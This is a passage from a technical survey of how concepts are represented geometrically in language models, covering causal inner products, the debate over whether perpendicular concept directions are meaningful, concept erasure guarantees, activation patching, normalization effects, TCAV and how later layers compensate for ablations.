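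Finding M from a list of concepts would take thousands of them, so Park and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept says little about its value for a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In ordinary text, where some words are much more common than others, this could easily fail.)

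This assumption still leaves d numbers free. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and making d concepts mutually perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. For LLaMA-2 7B, 4,096 numbers remain, which amount to a length for each concept direction. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting them. They choose

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

the inverse covariance of the word vectors, with every word weighted equally. This gives all the concept coordinates the same variance across the vocabulary. Changing coordinates so that M becomes the ordinary dot product is called whitening.

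The free numbers affect the angles between directions, except the right angles between separable concepts. In the new coordinates of the table, the step from "king" to "Queen" is (1, 0.8), at 51° to the gender direction. Stretching the second axis by a factor of ten gives another causal inner product, in which that angle is 7° and gender and capitalisation are still perpendicular.

Once someone chooses the inverse covariance, though, the angles it defines no longer depend on A, because the covariance changes along with the word vectors. They still depend on the choice to weight all words equally. With the probability-weighted covariance that Park and colleagues adopted in 2026, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on h. For example, if nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the weighted variance in the direction from "father" to "mother" is almost zero.

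### The heatmap of 27 concepts

To test the inverse covariance, Park and colleagues calculated the inner product for every pair of their 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2 and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most values were close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise similarly, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

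The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, although frequent→infrequent overlapped with many concepts it should be independent of. It also didn't show the overlap between English→French and the two other pairs that involve French, which the causal inner product did show. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings, but the ordinary dot product did not. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input words as to predict output words.

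Jiang and colleagues offer a reason why the dot product might work. In their simplified model of language, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the objective doesn't require it. The Gemma result shows that we can't assume this always happens.

### Would random vectors look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that right angles like these are trivial. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For LLaMA-2 7B that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so unrelated directions will be nearly perpendicular whether or not the model has learned anything.

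Whitening adds to the effect because it spreads the word vectors out as evenly as it can. Suppose there were only six words, a to f, with six perpendicular vectors of length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and represent a category by the average of its words' vectors. Then

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − b) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

so being a blegg is perpendicular to the difference between two kinds of blegg, although the category is made up. Real vocabularies have far more words than dimensions, so the relation holds only approximately.

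Their main target is *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that extends the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal. It proves, for example, that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal". Moving towards "animal" should not make birds more likely relative to mammals.

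Golechha and colleagues ran the paper's code on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles. They also found the right angles after replacing Gemma's word vectors with random ones.

A third test is less convincing because it relies on the angle between joy and sadness, which the theory doesn't predict. The theory predicts a right angle between "emotion" and the difference between joy and sadness. In the test, joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, and Golechha and colleagues object that opposites should point in opposite directions.

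The natural control is to shuffle the vectors among the words and repeat the analysis with the same word lists. Shuffling leaves the covariance, and so the whitening, unchanged, so any difference in the results must come from which word has which vector. If right angles still appear after the shuffle, they are not evidence of learning.

The control would also test the blocks in the heatmap, which are more informative than the zeros because random vectors wouldn't normally produce them. But some of the verb block may just come from shared words. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" both contain "accept", so two concepts built on the same list of verbs would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all word vectors were random and perpendicular.

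Park, Choe and colleagues used such a shuffle to test whether their category vectors exist. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated each category's vector from some of its words. The category's other words had a coordinate near 1 along that vector, and random words had one near 0. This pattern disappeared after shuffling. So words in the same category do share a component, and it extends to words that weren't used to estimate the vector. The objection about right angles doesn't affect this result.

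*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses two shuffles as controls, one across the whole vocabulary and a finer one within each hierarchy of 15 concepts. The finer shuffle keeps the same set of vectors in each hierarchy, so it tests only whether each vector is in the right place in the hierarchy.

The objection also applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero causal inner products between language directions as a sign that the concepts are separable. The definition requires separable concepts to have orthogonal directions, but it doesn't imply the converse, and unrelated directions would also give near-zero values.

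A proposal for earlier layers faces the same difficulty. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product on internal activations that makes the basic units of representation perpendicular. To test it, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares activations for 128 random entities, such as people and places, from the database Wikidata. The angles were systematically shifted away from 90° under the ordinary dot product, but centred close to 90° across models and layers under the new inner product. Random vectors would also have angles close to 90°, so the result shows that the new inner product removes the shift, but not that it identifies the right units.

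A right angle between concept directions is better evidence when it wouldn't be expected by chance. For example, Uselis and colleagues studied vision models whose concept directions were much closer to perpendicular than those of an untrained network.

### What a claim about directions has to state

Yao and colleagues think that disputes like this one persist because papers leave part of their claim unstated. They want every claim about a representation to specify four things:

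- the object, such as a displacement, a probe or a subspace
- the procedure that calculates it from the activations
- the claim about it, such as that two directions are perpendicular
- the changes of coordinates that count as redescribing the same representation

The claim should come out the same after any of those changes. The more changes it survives, the stronger it is:

| Changes of coordinates | What survives |
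|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace, whether two subspaces intersect |
| Rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts | also angles, cosines and the directions of greatest variance |
| Rotations and shifts only | also lengths, distances and the strength of a steering vector |

The procedure used to find a direction can also narrow the claim. A difference of means works in any coordinates, but finding the direction of greatest variance requires an inner product, since stretching an axis changes which direction varies most. Fitting a probe with the usual penalty on large weights also requires an inner product.

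A displacement, such as a steering vector, and a probe are both lists of d numbers, but they change differently under a change of coordinates. Doubling every activation doubles displacements, but a probe's weights must halve to give the same readings. In general, if h becomes Bh, a displacement v becomes Bv and a probe w becomes B⁻ᵀw. These two rules agree only when B is a rotation or reflection. Under uniform rescaling, they still agree on direction but not on length.

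Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into nonzero displacements consistently in all coordinate systems. For any nonzero displacement assigned to a probe, some change of coordinates changes the displacement but not the probe. Park and colleagues make the same point in 2026, calling the addition of a probe vector to an activation a "basic type mismatch". With an inner product, probes can be converted into displacements.

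Many papers report cosines between probes and steering vectors, and these cosines assume an inner product. Yao and colleagues examine a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful, which compared probe weights and differences of means as steering directions. The method rescaled each direction to length one and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. This made the step size consistent under rotations and uniform rescaling, but using probe weights as a step still depended on the ordinary dot product.

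### The residual stream and attention keys

If an architecture allows a change of coordinates that leaves every output the same, a claim about the model's function must remain true after that change. Researchers therefore can't freely choose which changes to permit.

In an attention head, for example, the angle between two keys can change without affecting what the model computes. A head calculates a query vector q at one position and a key vector k at another, and the score q · k determines how much information flows between them. Replacing k with Ak and q with A⁻ᵀq leaves every score unchanged, and adjusting the network's weights can produce both replacements. With the matrix A from before, the perpendicular keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) end up 127° apart.

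Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This restricts the permitted changes to rotating and rescaling each pair separately, but rescaling can still change angles. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key and halving it in every query keeps all the scores the same, but the two keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6.

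This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens on the basis of cosines between their keys. Two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works. They suggest a distance that avoids the problem:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of [q · (k₁ − k₂)]² over the model's queries

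This is how much the attention score changes, on average, when one key replaces the other.

Changes to queries and keys don't affect the residual stream. The stream can be rotated as Barez and colleagues describe, but rotations preserve angles. A more general matrix usually won't work, because most transformers rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer uses it, and uneven stretching would disrupt that step. Angles in the residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than angles between keys, though this doesn't show that they reflect relations between concepts.

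### Objections and replies

Counting only rotations as redescriptions would avoid most of these complications. Yao and colleagues reply that the architecture sometimes rules this out, as it does for keys. Where the architecture allows it, the resulting claim is valid, but it is weaker than necessary if it also holds under a wider range of redescriptions.

A more serious objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues agree, but if the angles could change without affecting the outputs, they are specific to those weights and the training run that produced them. Anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

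Some evidence of stability comes from comparing different models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares how similar each model's activations are for the same words. The patterns matched across language models much better when the words appeared in real contexts than in scrambled ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. However, an overall match doesn't establish that the angle between two particular concept directions is stable.

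The remaining objection is that the framework only relabels assumptions papers already make. Yao and colleagues respond by citing the dispute between Park and Golechha as an example. Their framework restates it as the question of which inner product supports the claim that concepts are perpendicular. The restated question is clearer, but answering it still takes experiments such as the shuffle.

### Right angles by construction

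Sometimes directions are perpendicular because researchers made them so. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, started with concept vectors for 40 attributes in photos of celebrities. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar vectors. They then adjusted the vectors to minimise

(error in fitting the concepts) + α × ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

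where the rows of C are the concept vectors, I is the identity matrix and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared entries. The second term is zero when the vectors all have length one and are perpendicular.

Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost exactly perpendicular and on average still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Some concepts (such as "pale skin") became easier to read and others (such as "young") became harder. When α was very large, accuracy dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the fit to the concepts.

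The network's weights never changed, so the right angles between the directions are not evidence of how the network had arranged the concepts. A space with many more than 40 dimensions can easily hold 40 perpendicular directions.

They can still be useful. In an image generator, adding the original necktie vector also produced moustaches and glasses, while adding the adjusted vector produced mainly a necktie. In another test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photos of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the photos with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so the original timestamp vector, essentially a difference of means, should contain about 0.4 times the step for a box. Removing this vector lowered accuracy on ordinary photos. Removing the adjusted vector lowered it less and made the classifier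 less dependent on the timestamp.

This correction makes sense if the concepts overlap only because they occur together in the data, but it introduces an error if the network's own encoding directions overlap. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example were 37° apart, so making them perpendicular would turn at least one of them 26° or more away from the direction in which its concept moves h.

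Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, separate these two sources of overlap. They attached small trainable networks to a frozen image and text model and estimated directions for 256 visual concepts. To account for concepts that occur together, they used a regression on all the concept labels at once. They measured overlap as the root-mean-square cosine between directions, and tested whether adding up ten of an image's attributes would retrieve it from among 278 images:

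| Training of the added networks | Directions used | Overlap | Image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to captions | differences of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Matching images to captions | joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Matching images to captions | joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Also penalised for overlap | joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Accounting for co-occurrence removed about a third of the overlap but barely improved retrieval. Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterwards gave about half as much improvement as training the representation itself to separate the concepts. Concepts can therefore still interfere in the activations even when their directions have zero overlap.

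The trained overlap of 0.057 is close to the 0.0625 expected for random directions in this 256-dimensional space. The separation also made individual concepts somewhat harder to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the directions from the full method scored 0.868, compared with 0.907 for differences of means.

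## What the split implies for later layers

The choice of inner product determines how h splits into a part along a concept direction and a part orthogonal to it, but not what the later layers g do with either part. Only one guarantee holds for every g, and it requires more than orthogonality.

### The independence guarantee

An activation can be split into a concept component and a remainder, h = h_C + h_R. If h_R is statistically independent of the concept C, then after h_C is replaced with the same constant vector k for every input, the later layers' output, g(k + h_R), contains no information about C.

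To prove this, pick any set A of outputs, and let S be the set of remainders that lead to an output in A. For every concept value c,

P(g(k + h_R) in A | C = c) = P(h_R in S | C = c) = P(h_R in S)

The first equality holds because k is constant, so the remainder alone determines the output. The second follows from the independence assumption. The last expression doesn't contain c, so every output is as likely for singular subjects as for plural ones.

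This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information to it:

I(C; g(k + h_R)) ≤ I(C; h_R)

The inequality also applies when erasure is imperfect. If the remainder contains 0.1 bits of information about grammatical number, the output contains at most 0.1 bits, however many layers g has.

In a transformer, h_R must include everything else that reaches the later layers. In the Othello network, a disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is. Suppose the remainder at one position contains only whether the disc is "mine", which on its own carries no information about colour. If the later layers get whose turn it is from another position, they can combine the two and recover the colour.

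The guarantee also doesn't promise sensible output. Any constant k removes the concept, including one so unnatural that the network produces nonsense.

### Three networks with the same split

Let h = (p, r), where p is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and r is an unrelated property that is independent of p. Here are three possible networks:

- Unused: g(h) = r
- Additive: g(h) = p + r
- Interacting: g(h) = p × r

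Fixing p at 0 makes all three outputs independent of number, though the first network never used it. The second network uses both the concept component and the remainder, and changing singular to plural always adds 2 to its output. In the third, the same change adds 2r, which can be positive or negative. The activations and the split are identical for all three networks, so we can't use them to determine which network we have.

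The gap between formation and use exists in human vision too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a possible case of information that a model's activations contain but the model doesn't use. The paper's small transformers were trained on balanced bracket sequences such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The activations also contained the depth, or the number of brackets still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, but deleting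 the probe's directions didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

"Unused" may still be too strong a word for the depth and distance directions. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that these directions help compute where attention goes. The models had only two layers and one attention head, so larger models may behave differently.

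### When linear erasure is enough

Linear erasure, which LEACE achieves with the least change to the activations, only makes the class averages of the remainder equal. If g is linear, with g(h) = W h + c, the class averages of the output are then equal too, so no linear readout of the output can beat a constant guess.

A single nonlinear layer can recover a concept after linear erasure. In the earlier example with digits, two ReLUs could still separate the 2s from the 3s. The guarantee didn't apply because the remainder still depended on the digit.

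Even linear erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the eraser, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out.

### A linear output head

In many image classifiers, the class scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. The network averages these activations over all locations in the image, then takes the dot product of the average with a weight vector w for each class.

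Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, use this to divide a class score among concepts. They cluster the activations, fit a subspace to each cluster, and add the orthogonal complement of all these subspaces to cover whatever they leave out. As long as the subspaces are linearly independent, every activation splits in exactly one way:

h = h_1 + … + h_n + h_⊥

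h · w + constant = h_1 · w + … + h_n · w + h_⊥ · w + constant

The contributions add up exactly for every image. Deleting a concept's component lowers the score by that concept's contribution, whatever else the image contains. A concept whose subspace is perpendicular to w contributes nothing to this class score. Since averaging over locations is also linear, the same formula gives how much each part of the image contributed through each concept.

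But exact addition is no evidence for a particular split. Take the happy cat again, with h = (1.8, 0.6), and let w = (2, 1), which gives a score of 4.2:

| Split | Cat's contribution | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding vectors for "cat" and "happy" | 2 | 2.2 |
| Projection onto the cat vector, plus the orthogonal component | 3.6 | 0.6 |

Both rows add up to 4.2 because the head is linear, but the choice of split determines how much of that total goes to "cat". Vielhaben and colleagues restrict the exact sum to layers followed only by linear operations. The exact sum applies to scores rather than probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear.

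### A classifier on top

Choosing the class with the highest score is also a nonlinear step, and it can recover a linearly erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved two results about this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They call activations log-linearly guarded if a log-linear model, such as logistic regression, can't predict C noticeably better than a constant guess.

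The first result applies to a concept with two values, such as a writer's gender, and a classifier with two outputs, such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews. If the activations are guarded, the classifier's outputs reveal at most a little about the concept. Guessing gender from the classifier's output amounts to applying a linear cutoff to h, so if no such cutoff predicts gender, the output can't predict it either.

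The proof assumes that readouts have only two levels of confidence, one on each side of the cutoff. This matters in the earlier example, where the class averages were equal but a cutoff at 0 still classified four of six activations correctly. A readout with two levels of confidence could use that cutoff, so those activations don't meet the theorem's condition, although they do meet LEACE's.

The second result is about classifiers with more than two outputs, and the earlier exclusive-or example illustrates it. The activations are the four corners of a square, and C is whether the two coordinates have different signs. Both classes average (0, 0), so C is linearly erased, but it can still be recovered from a classifier with one output per corner. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this for concepts that are constant within each region of a suitable partition.

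This is relevant to language models, whose last layer chooses among thousands of tokens. The token scores are linear in h, but choosing the token is a nonlinear step. This weakens an argument that the paper attributes to earlier work, that the last layer couldn't recover a linearly erased concept because it is linear.

The results for two outputs and for many use different conditions, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it looks. In the square, a classifier that outputs "yes" only at (1, 1) has two outputs and still leaks the concept, since every "yes" means that the signs match. If both concept values are equally common and no linear cutoff does better than chance, a theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that h has the same distribution for both values. The remainder is then independent of the concept, so extra outputs can't leak it either. In practice, erasure is approximate, and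 small advantages for many cutoffs can add up.

In an experiment on short biographies, the team erased gender from BERT's activations until a linear classifier could predict it at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. The outputs of classifiers trained to tell two professions apart then revealed little about gender. But when the team trained classifiers specifically to reveal gender, four to eight outputs were enough to recover it almost perfectly. Those outputs didn't correspond to professions, so the experiment shows that a later layer could recover gender, but not that an ordinary one does.

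### When the effect depends on the remainder

A network's response to a concept can depend on everything else in h, as the -s ending in English illustrates. Plural nouns usually end in -s ("kids"), plural verbs in the present tense don't ("walk"), and "walked" is the same in the singular and plural.

Let p be 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Let r be −1 if the next word is a past-tense verb, 0 if it is a noun and 1 if it is a present-tense verb. Two ReLUs can then calculate whether the word should end in -s:

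g(p, r) = ReLU(p + r) − 2 ReLU(p + r − 1)

| Next word | Output for singular | Output for plural | Effect of plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb ("walked") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noun ("kid", "kids") | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Present-tense verb ("walks", "walk") | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The concept has its own axis, perpendicular to the remainder, and the two can be statistically independent, but the concept's effect still depends on the remainder. If the three kinds of word are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though number matters for two of them.

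The interaction between p and r is the amount by which the concept's effect changes when the remainder changes from r to r′:

[g(1, r′) − g(0, r′)] − [g(1, r) − g(0, r)]

Between nouns and present-tense verbs, the interaction is −1 − 1 = −2. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another input, as in the swapping test. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that one common form of activation patching includes the interaction in its results. The interaction is zero if g is the sum of a function of the component and a function of everything else. For a smooth g, its size is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance everything else moves, and the greatest curvature of g in that region.

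Similar inputs should therefore produce small interactions. To test this, the researchers compared two ways of patching each attention head. One puts the head's activation from prompt B into a run on prompt A, and the other does the reverse. Without interactions, both have the same effect. The researchers ranked the heads by their effect under each method. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For a task about which years are later than a given one, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

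Tracr, a program that compiles explicit instructions into networks, gives every variable its own perpendicular subspace. Of the 129 Tracr networks tested, 99 had no measurable interaction. In the others, some operation combined two changing variables, for example by comparing two counts. So even storing variables in perpendicular subspaces doesn't make their effects additive if a later step reads two of them together.

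*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence in language models that answer questions about relations between several entities. A component for the relation stayed recognisable across questions, but the prompt changed how strongly it affected the output and could even reverse the effect.

### Normalization

In simplified terms, most transformers divide h by its length before passing it to the next layer. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If we set the first coordinate to zero, h becomes (0, 4), and the next layer receives (0, 1). The edit leaves the second coordinate of h at 4, but its normalized value rises from 0.8 to 1.

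Deleting a direction therefore amplifies everything perpendicular to it. If s is the cosine between h and the deleted direction, the amplification is

1 / √(1 − s²)

For (3, 4), the cosine s is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. When s is 0.1, the factor is only 1.005, so the effect is negligible for a single direction that makes up a small part of h.

Normalization also makes the concept component interact with the rest of h. A concept component of 3 becomes 0.6 after normalization if the rest of h has length 4, but 0.07 if the rest has length 40.

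Normalization can even spread information about a concept into the remainder. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for plural and 0 for singular, and the second coordinate, the remainder, is always 4. Before normalization, the second coordinate carries no information about grammatical number. Afterwards, it is 0.8 for plural and 1 for singular, so it fully determines grammatical number. This doesn't contradict the independence guarantee, which requires fixing the first coordinate before normalization. But a remainder can be independent of the concept on one side of a normalization step and not on the other.

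### Angle and length

Since the next layer mostly receives the orientation of h, it can make sense to split off its length first. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write

h = ‖h‖ (c u + √(1 − c²) v)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, c is the cosine between h and the concept direction u, and v is the direction of the component of h orthogonal to u. For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the length is 5, c is 0.6 and v is (0, 1).

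There are two ways to raise the cosine to 0.8. Rotating h to (4, 3) keeps its length at 5 but shrinks the orthogonal component. Adding a multiple of u gives (5.33, 4), which leaves the orthogonal component unchanged but raises the length to 6.67. Both become (0.8, 0.6) after normalization. The two edits can still have different effects, because later layers add their outputs to the unnormalized h, and a longer h makes up more of the total.

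Across seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, probes for sentiment, truthfulness and toxicity were about as accurate when trained on normalized activations as when trained on the originals. Probes that received only the activations' length stayed near chance. So for these concepts, the information that probes could read was in the activations' orientation.

Length still affected output quality. With the cosine raised to 0.7, making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that strong steering at a constant length leaves too little room for other information, which fits the shrinking orthogonal component in the example. They steered at only one layer per model, about three quarters of the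 way through.

### Derivatives as a measure of use

Instead of removing a component, one can ask how the output responds to a slight increase in it. Kim and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They train a linear classifier to separate activations for images with a concept, such as stripes, from activations for other images. The resulting direction u is a concept activation vector. For a class such as "zebra" with score g(h), the sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

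S(h) = ∇g(h) · u

The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. With a linear head, S is w · u for every image, so the score is always 0 or 1. A nonlinear g can also give scores in between.

Even a meaningless direction has a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different comparison images and check whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

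The score counts only signs, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (2026) says that this can make the score vary a lot between runs, and that in some cases the variance doesn't go away. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) says that concept activation vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mix several concepts, and depend on where in the image a concept appears.

A more basic problem is that TCAV takes the derivative along the classifier's weights, which are a decoding direction, when it should use the direction in which the concept moves h. In the signal and distractor example, the concept moved h along a = (1, 0), but the exact readout was b = (1, −1). Suppose the later layers respond only to the distractor, so that g(h) = h₂. The derivative along a is 0, which is correct. The derivative along b is negative for every input, so the TCAV score is 0, as if the concept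 always lowered the output. Pahde and colleagues found this kind of error in experiments. For a model that was insensitive to the concept, the score should have been 0.5, but directions from classifier weights could produce arbitrary scores.

Derivatives also describe only the effects of small changes. If g(x) = ReLU(x − 2), the derivative at x = 1 is zero, but raising x to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1.

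A recent method for language models averages derivatives over many contexts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here of the last layer's activations with respect to h at an earlier layer. They average it over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

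J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t)

The lens then replaces all the later layers with J and applies the model's own output step. Apart from normalization, the score of a word y is

γ(y) · J h = (Jᵀ γ(y)) · h

Every word y in the vocabulary has a direction Jᵀγ(y) at every layer. At the last layer, this is the word vector γ(y), apart from its length. At earlier layers, it is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output y at the current position or later.

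A derivative from one prompt combines the model's general tendency to express a concept with the way it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to isolate the general tendency. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

But averaging can also hide a concept. In the example with the -s ending, the derivatives halfway between singular and plural are 0, +1 and −1 for the three kinds of word, so their average is zero. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also applies J to the whole activation, and a linear approximation may miss what g does with a change that large.

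*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's behaviour on real data doesn't determine a readout of this kind.

### How later layers compensate

Removing a component often changes the output less than its size would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect.

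Normalization accounts for some of this. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing an attention head tends to shorten the activation, so the next normalization step amplifies what is left. The model still recovered a significant part of the lost log-odds when every later component except the normalization factor was held constant.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones during ordinary operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and the average cosine between the two additions was about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued.

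In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer responded to one added unit by subtracting about one unit along many of the directions that mattered most, but along others it added roughly half a unit more. A concept component along a direction that the next layer cancels can be easy to read at one layer and gone at the next, so an intervention there may have little effect. Removing a layer's contribution altogether often made the next layer shift towards the missing vector, especially early in the network.

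This can look like an active repair, but a fixed linear response is enough to explain it. Suppose a later unit always subtracts 0.4 times the concept component p, and another route contributes 2:

y = p + 2 − 0.4 p

The output is 2.6 when p = 1 and 2 when p = 0. Removing p lowers the output by only 0.6, although its direct contribution was 1, because the later unit's offsetting contribution of −0.4 also disappears.

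Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this pattern in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ in these neurons from +1, its normal value, to −1, its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer:

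contribution = constant + γ λ

Here γ is the slope for that later direction. It differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions and was negative for 52 of those 68. These 52 directions work against the main neurons, so they contribute more to the correct answer when the signal weakens. Lines fitted at λ = +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half steps with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here. The evidence comes from one task and one answer position, and the researchers had selected the 81 directions for their links to words about truth.

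They also show that deleting a signal by setting it to zero isn't neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it four units below neutral, while the false statement moves it only one. Any constant satisfies the independence guarantee, because the guarantee concerns only information, but the choice of constant can change the measurement of how much later layers rely on a component.

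## Concepts that one direction does not capture

Some concepts can't have a single direction because of how their values are related. The days of the week, for example, repeat after seven steps. If every step from one day to the next were a positive multiple of the same nonzero vector, seven steps from Monday would end somewhere other than Monday. "The next day" therefore can't satisfy the definition by constant differences, however a network arranges the days.

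If a definition allows a concept to have several directions, it needs a test for whether those directions encode one concept or several separate ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) proposes such a test.

### Features that do not break apart

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. A feature with one number per input is the ordinary kind. If there are more, they rotate and shift the list and then cut it in two:

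R f + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation, c is a constant vector, and a and b are the two pieces. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes at least one of these true:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent.
- Mixture: the distribution of (a, b) consists of two distributions that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is in use at a time. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

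Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the feature's values that fall in a thin band around zero along one direction, over all directions and shifts. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

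### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the days at equal distances around a circle:

| Day | Activation |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

If all days are equally common, the two coordinates share 1.95 bits of information, and no rotation brings this any lower. A band of the width used in the paper contains at most two of the seven days. If each day had its own axis instead, six of the seven would have a coordinate of exactly zero along Monday's axis. (Taken literally, the mixture condition is too easy to meet with isolated points, because a line through any two of them puts both at zero. The score is more informative here.)

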